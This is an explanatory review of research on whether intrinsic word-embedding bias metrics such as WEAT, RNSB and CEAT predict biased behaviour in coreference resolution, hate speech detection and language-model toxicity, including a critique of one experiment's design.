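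They used Spanish only for hate speech. In a Spanish version of WinoBias, the grammatical gender of the occupation would usually give away the answer. One Spanish test concerned gender and the other bias against migrants. For the migrant test, they compared 15 names such as Joaquín and Matilde with 20 such as Brayan and Yeison, to see which group lay closer to pleasant words. (The effect size still works with lists of unequal length, because it uses means.)

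The researchers made a scatterplot for each combination of word set, embedding algorithm and type of gap, 32 in all. They hoped to see a clear positive correlation in every one, but didn't see it consistently for any task.

The exception was coreference with word2vec, where WEAT had a significant, moderate positive correlation with both the precision gap and the recall gap. With fastText there was no significant correlation. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had expected coreference to do best, because they considered WinoBias as well matched to WEAT as possible. They had also expected more trouble with fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from fragments of the word. "Childish" shares fragments with "child", so changing the text around one word also affects the other's vector in ways that are hard to predict.

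For English hate speech, the scatterplots showed no relationship. But within each kind of modified embedding, the recall gap did correlate with WEAT. The correlation was moderate and positive among the Attract-Repel embeddings, and moderate and negative among the balanced ones, so the two cancelled out when combined. This is worse for WEAT than a lack of correlation, since a higher score went with a larger gap in one case and a smaller gap in the other, and a developer who downloads an embedding can't know which case applies.

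The Spanish results were no better. For gender, no condition gave a positive correlation, and fastText gave a moderate negative one for precision. For migrants, the only positive correlation was between WEAT and the recall gap in balanced fastText embeddings, which Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues attribute to noise. The Spanish evidence is also more limited. Each bias had only one word set, and because Spanish words have more forms than English ones, it was hard to produce embeddings with evenly spread amounts of bias. Most of the points cluster in the middle of each plot.

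They concluded that WEAT is still useful for studying bias in human writing, but that nobody should use it to measure progress in debiasing.

### The second experiment: 45 embeddings per condition

Katô and Miyao kept the two embedding algorithms, the two English tasks and the same kinds of system. Their main changes were to use the extracted word sets and more embeddings. They varied the settings of each method, whereas Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had applied each method repeatedly until they reached a limit. This gave Katô and Miyao 45 embeddings for each condition, more than twice as many as before.

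One of the 45 embeddings is the original, and another 20 come from dataset balancing. A program keeps each stereotypical sentence with a probability of 0, 0.1, and so on up to 0.9, which gives ten embeddings with reduced bias. Applying the same ten probabilities to anti-stereotypical sentences gives ten with increased bias.

The remaining 24 come from Attract-Repel. Katô and Miyao set the attract margin to 0 or 1, the repel margin to 0 or 1, and λ to 0.1, 0.05 or 0.01, and they applied each of the 12 combinations in both directions. These values of λ are much higher than the one billionth that gave Mrkšić and colleagues their best results. A λ that small leaves the vectors almost free to move, while higher values keep them closer to where they started.

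Each source of words has its own group of 45. To test WEAT 6, 7 and 8, Katô and Miyao modified the embeddings with an expanded list of the words in those three sets. To test the occupations from WinoBias, they used an expanded list of those occupations and pronouns. The two conditions therefore differ in both the words they measure and the words they modify, and because these words overlap within each condition, the experiment itself may create part of the correlation.

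Katô and Miyao expanded the lists with 10 neighbours per word, fewer than their predecessors used, because 100 neighbours had brought "girly" into the male list. They then removed words that didn't fit, such as "kid" from a male list and "purple" from a list of pleasant words. For the racial lists, they used the dialect model to help decide which words to remove, and for first names they used a dataset of estimates of the racial make-up of the people with each name.

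Katô and Miyao trained 216 coreference systems to measure the gaps on WinoBias, 54 for each combination of embedding algorithm and word source. They trained ten systems on each original embedding to see how much the gap varies between training runs, and apparently only one on each of the 44 modified embeddings. Some of the scatter in their plots must therefore come from random variation between runs.

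### A second intrinsic metric

Katô and Miyao also tested Relative Negative Sentiment Bias (RNSB). Sweeney and Najafian (2019) proposed it in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings* because they thought distances between vectors reveal little about how an embedding might lead to discrimination. RNSB instead measures the predictions of a very simple classifier.

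In the original version, a logistic regression classifier learns to distinguish positive from negative words using only their vectors. It multiplies each number in a vector by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. After training, it scores words for nationalities or religions. These words are neutral, so if the embedding is fair, the classifier should give each of them the same probability of being negative.

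Suppose the probabilities for three nationalities are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. They happen to add up to 1, so they are already shares. RNSB is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these shares and equal shares of one third:

RNSB = 0.2 ln(0.2 × 3) + 0.2 ln(0.2 × 3) + 0.6 ln(0.6 × 3) ≈ 0.15

Equal probabilities would give an RNSB of 0. For words about national origin, Sweeney and Najafian found an RNSB of 0.62 with GloVe, 0.19 with word2vec and 0.01 with ConceptNet, an embedding that other researchers had found to be less biased.

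RNSB needed changes before it could replace WEAT. A later version accepts any two attribute sets and several target sets, but Katô and Miyao noticed that it pools all the target words, so it makes no difference which set a word belongs to. They therefore averaged the probabilities within each target set before computing their signed score.

They expected that RNSB might predict performance gaps well because it involves training a classifier, much as the extrinsic metrics do. But with the WinoBias words, this classifier has only four training examples, "he", "him", "she" and "her", each represented by 300 numbers.

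The small training set makes it possible to work out what RNSB measures. Katô and Miyao used a standard program that penalizes large weights, and with this penalty the learned weights are always a combination of the training vectors:

weights = c1 × she + c2 × her − c3 × he − c4 × him

The four constants are positive, so the classifier's score for "nurse" is the dot products of "nurse" with the two female words minus its dot products with the two male words, each multiplied by a constant, plus a number that is the same for every occupation. This is very close to the association that WEAT computes, except that WEAT uses cosines. In RNSB, words with longer vectors count for more, and the conversion into probabilities compresses extreme scores. Despite these differences, we might expect the two metrics to give similar results.

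### Strong correlations for coreference

The table gives Spearman correlations between each intrinsic metric and the WinoBias gap. Each range covers the gaps in precision, recall and F1. In the first column of results, the ranges also cover the three standard word sets.

| Embedding and sentence type | WEAT, standard sets | WEAT, extracted set | RNSB, extracted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, Type 1 | 0.03 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.84 | 0.56 to 0.58 |
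| word2vec, Type 2 | −0.16 to −0.09 | 0.90 to 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.60 |
| fastText, Type 1 | −0.12 to −0.08 | 0.91 | 0.66 to 0.67 |
| fastText, Type 2 | −0.22 to −0.17 | 0.88 to 0.89 | 0.57 to 0.58 |

With the standard word sets, none of the correlations between WEAT and the gap differs significantly from zero, and most are slightly negative. When WEAT uses the WinoBias occupations instead, every correlation is at least 0.83. The p-value is 0.0002 in each case. This is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two scores were unrelated, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

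If we pick two of the 45 embeddings at random, a correlation of 0.9 means that the one with the higher WEAT score also leads to the larger gap about 86 percent of the time, assuming that score and gap jointly follow a normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.6, as for RNSB, the figure would be about 71 percent, and with no correlation it would be 50 percent. The 45 embeddings range from strongly stereotyped to strongly anti-stereotyped. Two ordinary embeddings would usually be more alike, so WEAT would rank them correctly less often.

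The fastText results change how we should read the first experiment. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues attributed the lack of correlation with fastText to word fragments. With matched words, however, fastText does about as well as word2vec, so fragments can't be much of an obstacle in themselves. The mismatch between the word sets seems a better explanation, at least for coreference.

Katô and Miyao also failed to reproduce the one success of the standard sets, a moderate positive correlation that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had found for coreference with word2vec. They got correlations between −0.16 and 0.11 with the same three word sets and the same algorithm. It isn't clear why, but they used about seven times as much Wikipedia text, varied the bias differently, added fewer neighbours to the lists, and used Spearman's coefficient instead of Pearson's. If such details are enough to remove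 the correlation, it was too fragile to rely on.

RNSB has a moderate correlation, but Katô and Miyao don't consider it good enough to estimate the WinoBias gap, because embeddings with similar RNSB scores had very different gaps. RNSB does much worse than WEAT, which is surprising because both compare the occupations with the same four gender words. Vector length may be part of the reason. If bias modification changes the lengths of some vectors but not the angles between them, RNSB will change and WEAT will not. Whatever the reason, the result shows that the formula matters as well as the choice of words.

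### Weak correlations for hate speech

For hate speech detection, WEAT with the extracted sets gave much lower correlations.

| Bias and embedding | Precision gap | Recall gap | F1 gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, word2vec | −0.11 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Gender, fastText | −0.14 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Race, word2vec | 0.24 | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| Race, fastText | 0.09 | −0.13 | −0.23 |

With 45 embeddings, a correlation is significant at the 5 percent level if it is above about 0.29 or below about −0.29. Only the correlation of 0.33 for gender and recall meets this threshold (p = 0.021). RNSB gave another 12 correlations, between −0.17 and 0.29, and none is significant. One significant result out of 24 is about what we would expect by chance if the intrinsic metrics had no relationship with the gaps.

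The signs of the correlations look more encouraging than their sizes. Katô and Miyao predicted that WEAT would correlate negatively with the precision gap and positively with the recall gap for gender, and the reverse for race. They wrote that the results did not match these predictions well, but all eight precision and recall correlations in the table have the predicted sign. All 12 correlations have the wrong sign with the standard racial sets, which compare first names with pleasant and unpleasant words.

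The eight correct signs are limited evidence because they aren't independent. If they were, chance would produce all eight only once in 256 tries. But precision and recall tend to move in opposite directions, so one accident can produce two correct signs, and the word2vec and fastText embeddings come from the same tweets. Still, the pattern is more consistent with a weak real relationship than with none.

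The data also can't exclude a moderate relationship. The measured correlation is 0.24, but the true value could plausibly be as high as 0.5, even if we treat the 45 embeddings as independent observations. It could not plausibly be 0.9. Matched metrics therefore behave differently for hate speech than for coreference, and the difference is too large to be sampling error.

Matching the word sets did not help in every case. For gender bias with fastText, the standard sets gave correlations of −0.25 to −0.19 with the precision gap and 0.22 to 0.24 with the recall gap. These were slightly stronger than the correlations from the extracted set, which is odd because the standard sets have no obvious connection with abuse. With word2vec, the extracted set did better on the recall gap, where the standard sets gave weak negative correlations.

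Katô and Miyao report correlations for all 45 embeddings together. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had found opposite trends for balancing and Attract-Repel in this same task, and we can't tell from the combined figures whether that happened again. Separate correlations for the 20 balanced and the 24 Attract-Repel embeddings would answer this question without training any more systems.

### What a matched score can be used for

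Katô and Miyao conclude that intrinsic metrics can predict biased behaviour in coreference resolution but not in hate speech detection. They say they couldn't establish why, and that finding out might require testing more extrinsic metrics. Two tasks are too few to tell whether coreference resolution or hate speech detection is the unusual case.

Even for coreference, WEAT can't replace WinoBias despite the strong correlation, because an F1 gap of about 0.1 remained at a WEAT score of 0. This gap may come partly from the documents used to train the coreference system, which can contain their own stereotypes. A team could use the matched WEAT score to choose the more promising of two embeddings, but not to decide that a system is fair enough to release.

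*The SAME score* (2022) gives a mathematical argument for similar caution. It examines the existing cosine-based bias scores and concludes that each has at least one drawback that makes it unreliable for measuring how much bias there is. The paper proposes new scores, but in its experiments no cosine-based score fully captured the models' biases. It recommends running several tests until researchers agree on the best one.

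### Later work

Nobody seems to have repeated Katô and Miyao's experiment on static embeddings, so the strong correlation for coreference rests on one study. Researchers continue to cite the earlier result. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), for example, summarizes it as showing no reliable correlation that generalized across settings. That summary is still correct for the standard word sets, and the second experiment strengthens it. But a reader could easily take it to mean that bias in an embedding has no reliable effect on any system built on that embedding, and the WinoBias results are evidence against that.

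Goldfarb-Tarrant later looked for a better intrinsic metric. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022), she, Orgad and Belinkov found that compression, which measures how easily gender can be recovered from a model's representations, was a much more reliable sign of extrinsic gender bias than CEAT, the version of WEAT for language models. In her doctoral thesis, *Fairness in transfer learning for natural language processing* (2024), she advises against the most common intrinsic metric and recommends this kind of measurement instead, as predictive of downstream bias and robust to different modelling choices. It may not be robust to the choice of data, however, given what Orgad and Belinkov found when they switched datasets.

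## Can the experiment create the correlation it tests for?

When Katô and Miyao switched WEAT from the standard words to the WinoBias words, its correlation with the WinoBias gap rose from roughly zero to about 0.9. But a table in their paper shows that whenever they changed the words used to score the embeddings, they also changed the words used to modify them. They scored embeddings with the WinoBias occupations and pronouns after modifying them with an expanded list of those same words. They scored other embeddings with WEAT 6, 7 and 8 after modifying them with an expanded list of the WEAT words. The comparison therefore can't show which of the two changes produced the correlation.

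Katô and Miyao don't mention this among their limitations, and nobody seems to have tested it. The objection comes from analyzing their published design, so it shows only that another explanation is possible. They took the arrangement from Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, who deliberately matched their modification lists to their WEAT lists by type of bias. That is a natural way to get embeddings with a wide range of WEAT scores, since the easiest way to change a WEAT score is to move the vectors of the words it uses.

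### How one change can move both scores

The argument starts with what the modification does. The WinoBias lists contain 40 occupations and four pronouns, which makes 160 pairs. Half of these are stereotypical, such as "physician" and "he", and half are anti-stereotypical, such as "physician" and "she". The WEAT test statistic depends only on the cosines of these pairs:

test statistic = ½ × (sum over the 80 stereotypical pairs − sum over the 80 anti-stereotypical pairs)

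To reduce bias, Attract-Repel pushes stereotypical pairs apart and pulls anti-stereotypical pairs together, which comes close to lowering the WEAT statistic directly. If it lowered every stereotypical cosine by 0.05 and raised every anti-stereotypical one by 0.05, the statistic would fall by 4, and the difference between the two groups' mean associations would fall by 0.20. Expanding the lists adds more pairs but keeps the original 160. Dataset balancing also changes these pairs, but less directly.

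In WinoBias, a system must then link these same words. Grammar helps little in a Type 1 sentence, so much of the system's information comes from the vectors for the two occupations and the pronoun, which the modification has moved.

So a stronger modification should change both the WEAT score and the WinoBias gap, making the two correlate across the 45 embeddings, which are all variants of one original. A correlation produced this way doesn't show that WEAT would predict the gap for unmodified embeddings.

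The contrast between debiased and over-biased embeddings could account for much of the correlation by itself. Suppose every embedding with increased bias has a higher WEAT score and a larger gap than every embedding with reduced bias, but the two scores are unrelated within each half. Spearman's correlation would still be about 0.75. More generally, if the halves separate completely, the overall correlation is

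0.75 + 0.25 × the correlation within each half

Under that assumption, the reported correlations of 0.83 to 0.91 correspond to only about 0.3 to 0.6 within each half. WEAT would then separate stereotyped embeddings from anti-stereotyped ones well, but would be much worse at ranking embeddings that all lean the same way, as ordinary ones usually do. The halves probably overlap a little, because the weakest modifications leave an embedding close to the original. Calculating the correlation separately for the debiased and the over-biased embeddings would settle the question without any new training.

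### Did the gap vary in the unmatched condition?

The experiment's design may also explain the near-zero correlations with the standard word sets. Katô and Miyao produced the embeddings for this comparison by moving words such as "algebra", "poetry" and "salary". If the occupation words hardly moved, the WinoBias gap may hardly have changed from one embedding to the next, apart from random variation between training runs. Such a restricted range lowers a correlation even when the underlying relationship is strong.

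Suppose that differences in how an embedding places the occupations make the gap vary with a standard deviation of 0.10, and that random variation between training runs adds 0.04. A score that captured the placement of the occupations perfectly would have a correlation with the gap of

0.10 / √(0.10² + 0.04²) ≈ 0.93

If the modification moved the occupations only a tenth as much, the first figure would be 0.01 and the correlation would fall to 0.24, which isn't significantly different from zero with 45 embeddings. In this invented case even a perfectly matched metric would seem to fail, so we could learn very little about WEAT 7 from its failure.

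The four scatterplots in the paper all use extracted word sets, so they don't show how much the gap varied in the unmatched condition. The remaining plots are in the supplementary material, and readers can recalculate the scores with the published code. The relevant comparison is between the spread of the WinoBias gap in the unmatched condition and its spread among the ten systems that Katô and Miyao trained on each original embedding.

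The gap may have varied somewhat, because the unmatched modification partly overlapped with WinoBias. "He", "him", "she" and "her" are all in WEAT 7, so the modification moved the pronouns. The expansion may also have added a few occupations, for instance "CEO" as a neighbour of "executive".

This could explain why Katô and Miyao didn't reproduce the moderate correlation that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had found for coreference with word2vec. The earlier lists included 100 neighbours instead of 10, which probably brought in more occupations. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues illustrate Attract-Repel with "housekeeper" and "analyst", both WinoBias occupations. If those words were in their lists, they had unintentionally moved some of the task's own words. Their trends also weakened when they modified only the exact WEAT words, which fits this explanation, although a smaller modification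 could weaken the trends anyway.

### Shared words aren't enough

The hate speech detection results are the best evidence that the design doesn't automatically produce a strong correlation. Katô and Miyao modified the embeddings for this task with an expanded set of the extracted hate speech words and scored them with the same words, as they did for coreference, but the correlations were still weak.

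The printed plots suggest why. For racial bias with word2vec, the WEAT score runs from about −2 to 2, almost its whole possible range, while the precision gap stays between about −0.055 and −0.030. In the corresponding plot for coreference, the F1 gap runs from about −0.1 to 0.4, a range about 20 times as wide as the precision gap's. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had likewise noticed that, for gender, very different WEAT scores went with nearly the same recall gap.

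This narrow range has a different meaning from the one suspected in the unmatched coreference condition, where the words relevant to the task may not have moved. For hate speech, Katô and Miyao did move the extracted words, but the classifier's gap barely changed.

That rules out the simplest version of the objection, that an experiment which modifies and measures the same words must find a correlation. It doesn't refute the full argument, which also requires the task to depend heavily on the moved words. A WinoBias sentence is built around two occupations and a pronoun, but a tweet can be hateful without containing any of the eight or 19 words on the hateful list. If the full argument is right, the correlation should be strong for coreference and weak for hate speech, which is what Katô and Miyao found.

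### A response to an intervention is still evidence

The coreference result is also more than an artefact, because WinoBias doesn't force a system to rely on the distance between "physician" and "he". The system could have learned to use the rest of the sentence, in which case moving the occupation vectors would have changed the WEAT score but not the gap. The gap did change, so something about the moved vectors must affect the system's decisions. An intervention is better evidence about causes than a correlation across embeddings that happen to differ.

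Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had described this mechanism, writing that moving female words closer to certain career words directly helps a system with anti-stereotypical sentences. Their experiment was a poor test of it, at least to the extent that their word lists left out the occupations.

*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) takes the early studies to suggest that reducing bias in a model's representations doesn't necessarily make its behaviour fairer. Katô and Miyao's experiment suggests that it can for coreference, provided the modification targets the occupations.

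The experiment is good evidence that the placement of occupations and pronouns affects coreference systems. It is weaker evidence that matching the measured words produced the correlation, because the moved words changed as well. It is weaker still as evidence that WEAT can predict which of two downloaded embeddings will lead to a fairer system, because the experiment included no independently trained embeddings.

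### Lowering a score without removing the bias

Earlier work on debiasing shows why an embedding shouldn't be judged only on the words used to change it. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two embeddings that other researchers had debiased. One came from the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, which removes the gender direction from words that aren't gendered by definition. The other came from a training method that concentrates gender information in the last number of each vector, so users can drop it.

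Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male and 500 most female words according to the original embeddings, leaving out words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. They then sorted the debiased vectors into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original gender for 92.5 percent of words with the first debiasing method and 85.6 percent with the second, compared with 99.9 and 100 percent before debiasing. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It identified the original gender of 88.9 percent of words with the first method and 96.5 percent with the second.

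The bias remained in the distances among the supposedly neutral words. After debiasing, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". A system can learn from its training data that one of these words tends to go with women and then treat the others the same way.

Gonen and Goldberg repeated WEAT 6, 7 and 8 on the debiased embeddings, but used names such as "Amy" and "John" in all three because the debiasing methods already handled explicitly gendered words well. Every test still found a significant association. A test using "he" and "she" would have shown little bias, because the debiasing had targeted words like these.

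Bommasani and Liang found the same problem when they changed the formula. They evaluated eight combinations of embedding and debiasing method with both their own metric and the one each method was designed to improve. The targeted metric improved in all eight, but bias increased on their own metric in seven.

These results don't transfer directly to Katô and Miyao's embeddings, because balancing and Attract-Repel moved whole clusters of words in the earlier experiment. But the evidence for that movement was a plot, which is a rough check, and Katô and Miyao used different settings. Bias left in the clusters could be one reason a gap of about 0.1 remained at a WEAT score of 0. Gonen and Goldberg's clustering test would show whether that bias was there.

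There is a mathematical reason to expect such leftovers. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, prove that under certain conditions, removing the difference between "man" and "woman" from an embedding is equivalent to training it on text without bias between those two words. But the guarantee covers only the pairs that define the removed difference. A word can be neutral between "man" and "woman" and still be more strongly associated with "policeman" than with "policewoman", because the difference between "policeman" and "policewoman" may point in another direction.

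They also show how much a WEAT result can depend on the attribute words. In their embedding, "door" is more male than "curtain" if the attribute words are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female if they are "man" and "woman". The effect size has its maximum magnitude of 2 both times. This always happens with one word in each target list, because the standard deviation is then half the difference between the two words' associations, however small that difference is.

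These examples are contrived, and a result based on 40 occupations would be much harder to reverse. But the WinoBias attribute lists have only two words each, so it would be useful to check whether the correlation holds with "man" and "woman" or with first names instead. The effect size also doesn't depend on scale, so scores could range from −2 to 2 even if the modifications moved the vectors only slightly.

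Ethayarajh and colleagues identify another problem with treating 0 as neutral. Frequent words tend to have longer vectors, and the cosine divides by length. So if one attribute word is more common than the other, WEAT can give a nonzero score even when the target words are unbiased by their definition.

### Crossing the words moved with the words measured

The simplest way to separate the two differences is to score each group of embeddings with both kinds of word set. The table shows the Spearman correlations with the WinoBias gap that Katô and Miyao reported, and the two combinations for which they reported none.

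| Words used to modify the embeddings | Scored with WEAT 6, 7 and 8 | Scored with WinoBias words |
|---|---|---|
| WEAT words and neighbours | −0.22 to 0.11 | Not reported |
| WinoBias words and neighbours | Not reported | 0.83 to 0.91 |

Filling in the table would require no new embeddings or coreference systems, because Katô and Miyao have already measured the WinoBias gap for both groups. Someone with their files would only have to calculate more WEAT scores, and calculating all the scores in the original study took about two hours.

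The more informative of the missing results is the correlation for embeddings modified with WinoBias words but scored with WEAT 6, 7 and 8. The gap is known to vary widely among these embeddings, so a restricted range in the gap can't explain a weak correlation. If the correlation were near zero, the choice of measured words would clearly matter, as Katô and Miyao concluded. If it were strong, the measured words would matter much less than they thought. In that case, the modification would have changed "he" and "she" enough to affect any WEAT score that used them, and the correlation would have depended mainly on modifying the task's own words.

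For embeddings modified with WEAT words but scored with WinoBias words, a strong correlation would be impressive because the matched score would have predicted the gap even though the modification didn't target the occupations. A weak correlation would be hard to interpret unless the gap varied clearly more than it does between training runs.

Orgad and Belinkov did part of such an experiment by keeping their occupation classifiers the same and switching only the dataset used for compression. The correlation disappeared, which supports Katô and Miyao's view that the measured data matters in its own right, although compression is a different metric from WEAT. Orgad and Belinkov recommend holding either the metric or the dataset fixed in any comparison, and the same reasoning applies to the words used to modify an embedding.

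*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports a fully crossed experiment on a different kind of bias, in which a cue in the prompt triggers the bias in a language model. One example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The experiment subtracts the direction associated with one bias from the model's internal state and then measures all of the biases. Subtracting a direction had some effect on the other biases, but the largest effect was always on the bias associated with that direction. If word embeddings behave similarly, the two missing correlations might both be weak but not zero.

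### Holding out occupations

Even with the word lists crossed, the condition that worked still moves and measures the same words. To separate them, researchers could split the 40 occupations into two halves, each with ten male and ten female occupations. They would modify the embeddings with one half, then calculate both WEAT and the WinoBias gap using only the other. They would also have to keep the expansion from adding held-out occupations as neighbours. For example, if "nurse" is in the first half and "receptionist" in the second, the expansion mustn't add "receptionist".

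If the two scores still rose and fell together, the correlation couldn't be due only to the modification directly changing the measured occupations. If the gap changed but WEAT didn't, the system would be using some feature of the embedding that WEAT doesn't measure, perhaps the clusters that Gonen and Goldberg found. If neither changed, we would learn only that the modification doesn't spread to other occupations, not whether WEAT predicts the gap.

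The main drawback of holding out half the occupations is lower precision. If each sentence pairs a male with a female occupation, only about a quarter of the 3,160 sentences would contain two held-out occupations, which would roughly double the random error in the gap. Swapping the halves and repeating the experiment would recover some of the lost precision. The pronouns are harder to hold out because the WinoBias sentences contain them, but researchers could modify the embeddings with "man", "woman", "brother" and "sister" and measure with "he" and "she".

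### Embeddings that nobody modified

Even with held-out occupations, the same intervention would still affect both scores. The only way to avoid this is to use embeddings trained independently on news, books, Wikipedia and other text, and leave their bias unchanged. A developer choosing between embeddings is in the same situation.

Katô and Miyao had a reason to avoid this design. They criticized Cao and colleagues for using 19 language models without debiasing any of them, arguing that a correlation study needs data points with many different amounts of bias. A narrow range of bias can indeed lower the correlation even when the underlying relationship is the same. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 across the modified embeddings, and the unmodified ones vary only a quarter as much. With the same amount of noise, the correlation among the unmodified embeddings would be about 0.46. A weak correlation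 among them would therefore be compatible with the strong one already published.

Even if the correlation is only 0.46, about 35 embeddings would give an 80 percent chance of a significant result. At the speeds Katô and Miyao report, training 35 word2vec embeddings on text the size of Wikipedia would take about 140 hours on nine processors, and training one coreference system for each embedding would take about 44 hours in total on a graphics processor. Their own coreference experiment took 1,080 hours for the embeddings and 270 hours for the coreference systems.

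The 35 would have to be trained separately, because variants of one embedding aren't independent evidence. *Debiasing isn't enough!* (2022) reports weak and inconsistent correlations across 28 language models, but those models were seven originals and three debiased versions of each. Its intrinsic scores also came from standard benchmarks, not the task data, so it doesn't test a matched metric.

If matched WEAT scores predicted the gap among independent embeddings, a developer could use them to shortlist embeddings for coreference. Researchers would first have to check that the scores didn't just reflect embedding quality, because an embedding trained on more text might both learn stereotypes more clearly and produce a better coreference system. If the scores didn't predict the gap even though it varied enough, the placement of the occupations could still affect coreference, as the interventions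 suggest, but other differences between embeddings would matter more. WEAT might then help explain why a particular system is biased, but it would be a poor way to choose an embedding.

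## Does matching the words help with language models?

Matching probably helps, but most of the evidence comes from one small study of older models. In 2022, Cao and colleagues replaced the unpleasant words in an intrinsic metric with toxic ones. This raised the metric's correlation with toxicity metrics in eight of nine comparisons across up to 19 language models, but most of the correlations were still too weak to rule out chance. The largest model had 2.7 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for current models, which are far larger and trained differently.

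### Association without fixed vectors

WEAT needs one vector for each word, but in a language model such as BERT, "stick" has different vectors in "a stick" and "let's stick to", and even "nurse" has a slightly different one in every sentence. To compare "nurse" with "she", researchers must first choose sentences that contain these words.

Many bias metrics for language models use templates, short sentences such as "This is the nurse" that are supposed to add no meaning of their own. Guo and Caliskan (2020) pointed out in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases* that a bias can appear in one context and not in another. BERT completes "Men excel in" with "science" and "Women excel in" with "sports", but it completes both "The man is known for his" and "The woman is known for her" with "wit".

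Their alternative, the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), repeats WEAT over many real contexts:

1. Collect sentences that contain the test's words from 500 million Reddit comments posted in 2014.
2. Compute each word's vector in each of its sentences.
3. Pick one vector at random for every word and calculate the WEAT effect size.
4. Repeat the third step 10,000 times and take a weighted average.

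Random picks are necessary because there are so many combinations. With 20 words and just two sentences for each, there are already 2^20, or about a million. The weighted average is

combined effect size = (sum of v_i × ES_i) / (sum of v_i), where v_i = 1 / (V_i + σ²)

ES_i is the effect size from draw i, V_i is its sampling variance, and σ² is the variance between draws. Suppose three draws give effect sizes of 1.2, 0.6 and −0.3, with sampling variances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and σ² is 0.4. The weights are 2, 1.67 and 2, and the combined effect size is 0.49. That looks like a moderate stereotype, although the third draw showed the opposite association.

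Cao and colleagues used CEAT slightly differently, giving each social group its own score (for example, how much closer "woman" is to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones) and then comparing the groups.

### Changes in probability

Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, did without vectors. BERT learns by filling in blanks, so they measured how much the rest of a sentence changes the probability of a word. Their Increased Log Probability Score (ILPS) for "he" and "doctor" is

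ILPS = ln [ probability of "he" in "... is a doctor" / probability of "he" in "... is a ..." ]

The denominator corrects for "he" being a likely word anyway. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2022), BERT fills the blank before "is a doctor" with "he" 62 percent of the time and "she" 32 percent. Suppose that with "doctor" blanked out too, the figures were 50 and 20 percent (invented for illustration). The score would be 0.22 for "he" and 0.47 for "she". By this metric "doctor" leans female because it raises the probability of "she" by a larger factor, even though "he" is still almost twice as likely.

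Cao and colleagues applied the score in the other direction. They named the group, as in "The woman is ...", and measured how much this raised the probability of a word such as "happy". The two directions can give different scores in practice, because a language model's probabilities for different prompts need not be consistent with a single joint distribution. If they were, the scores would be the same, because the score is a PMI, which is symmetric.

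Kurita and colleagues tried both approaches on BERT with five standard WEAT tests. WEAT on BERT's vectors found no significant bias in any test, while the difference in ILPS between groups was significant in all five. Husse and Spitz (2022) couldn't fully reproduce these results in *Mind Your Bias*. For gender with career and family words, they got a non-significant effect size of 0.54 instead of 1.12. For flowers and insects, the effect size was 0.41 with a shortened word list and 0.09 with the full one, so the score depends heavily on the word list.

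Kurita and colleagues also made an early attempt at matching. They extracted 20 topics from a dataset of Wikipedia passages in which a system must decide which of two people, if either, a pronoun refers to. They then scored the 15 most prominent words of each topic for male bias. The more male the topics of a passage, the more likely the system was to decide that a female pronoun referred to neither person. The correlation was 0.207, which accounts for about 4 percent of the variation, although they describe the two as "highly correlated". It also compares passages within one system, so it doesn't show whether the score would rank different models correctly.

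### The 19 models

Cao and colleagues compared 19 language models: four versions of ALBERT, two each of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, four of GPT-2, three of GPT-Neo, and compressed versions of RoBERTa and GPT-2. They studied toxicity, sentiment and stereotypes, each for gender, race and religion.

For two of the toxicity metrics, Cao and colleagues further trained each model to detect toxic text, using Jigsaw Toxicity for one and HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, for the other. They then measured how often the model wrongly flagged harmless texts that mentioned each group. For BOLD, the models completed sentence openings about each group, and separate classifiers rated the results for toxicity, sentiment and stereotypes. ALBERT, XLNet and the compressed RoBERTa weren't suited to writing text, which left 12 models for BOLD.

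The bias score for every metric was the variance of the group scores, so a positive correlation means that models that treat groups unequally on one metric also tend to do so on the other. With the original word sets, there was little sign of this. CEAT's correlations with the toxicity metrics ranged from −0.12 to 0.41, and ILPS's from −0.53 to 0.73. For stereotypes, the intrinsic metric was StereoSet, which measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite. Its correlations with the BOLD metrics ranged from −0.32 to 0.10.

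### Toxic words instead of unpleasant ones

CEAT's usual pleasant and unpleasant words suit sentiment better than toxicity, so Cao and colleagues recalculated CEAT with 20 toxic and 20 anti-toxic words from the Jigsaw comments. The table shows the correlations before and after the change.

| Extrinsic metric | Models | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw, false alarms | 19 | −0.12 → 0.04 | −0.06 → 0.08 | 0.28 → 0.42 |
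| HateXplain, false alarms | 19 | −0.12 → 0.17 | −0.05 → 0.49 | 0.23 → 0.43 |
| BOLD, toxicity | 12 | 0.21 → 0.91 | 0.41 → 0.41 | 0.19 → 0.56 |
| BOLD, sentiment | 12 | −0.03 → −0.46 | 0.67 → −0.18 | −0.42 → 0.38 |

The average of the nine toxicity correlations rose from 0.11 to 0.39. The sentiment correlations are a useful check, because toxic words match sentiment less well than pleasant and unpleasant words do. CEAT's correlation with sentiment fell for gender and, more sharply, for race, but not for religion. If the new words had simply made CEAT a better metric, its correlation with sentiment should have risen too.

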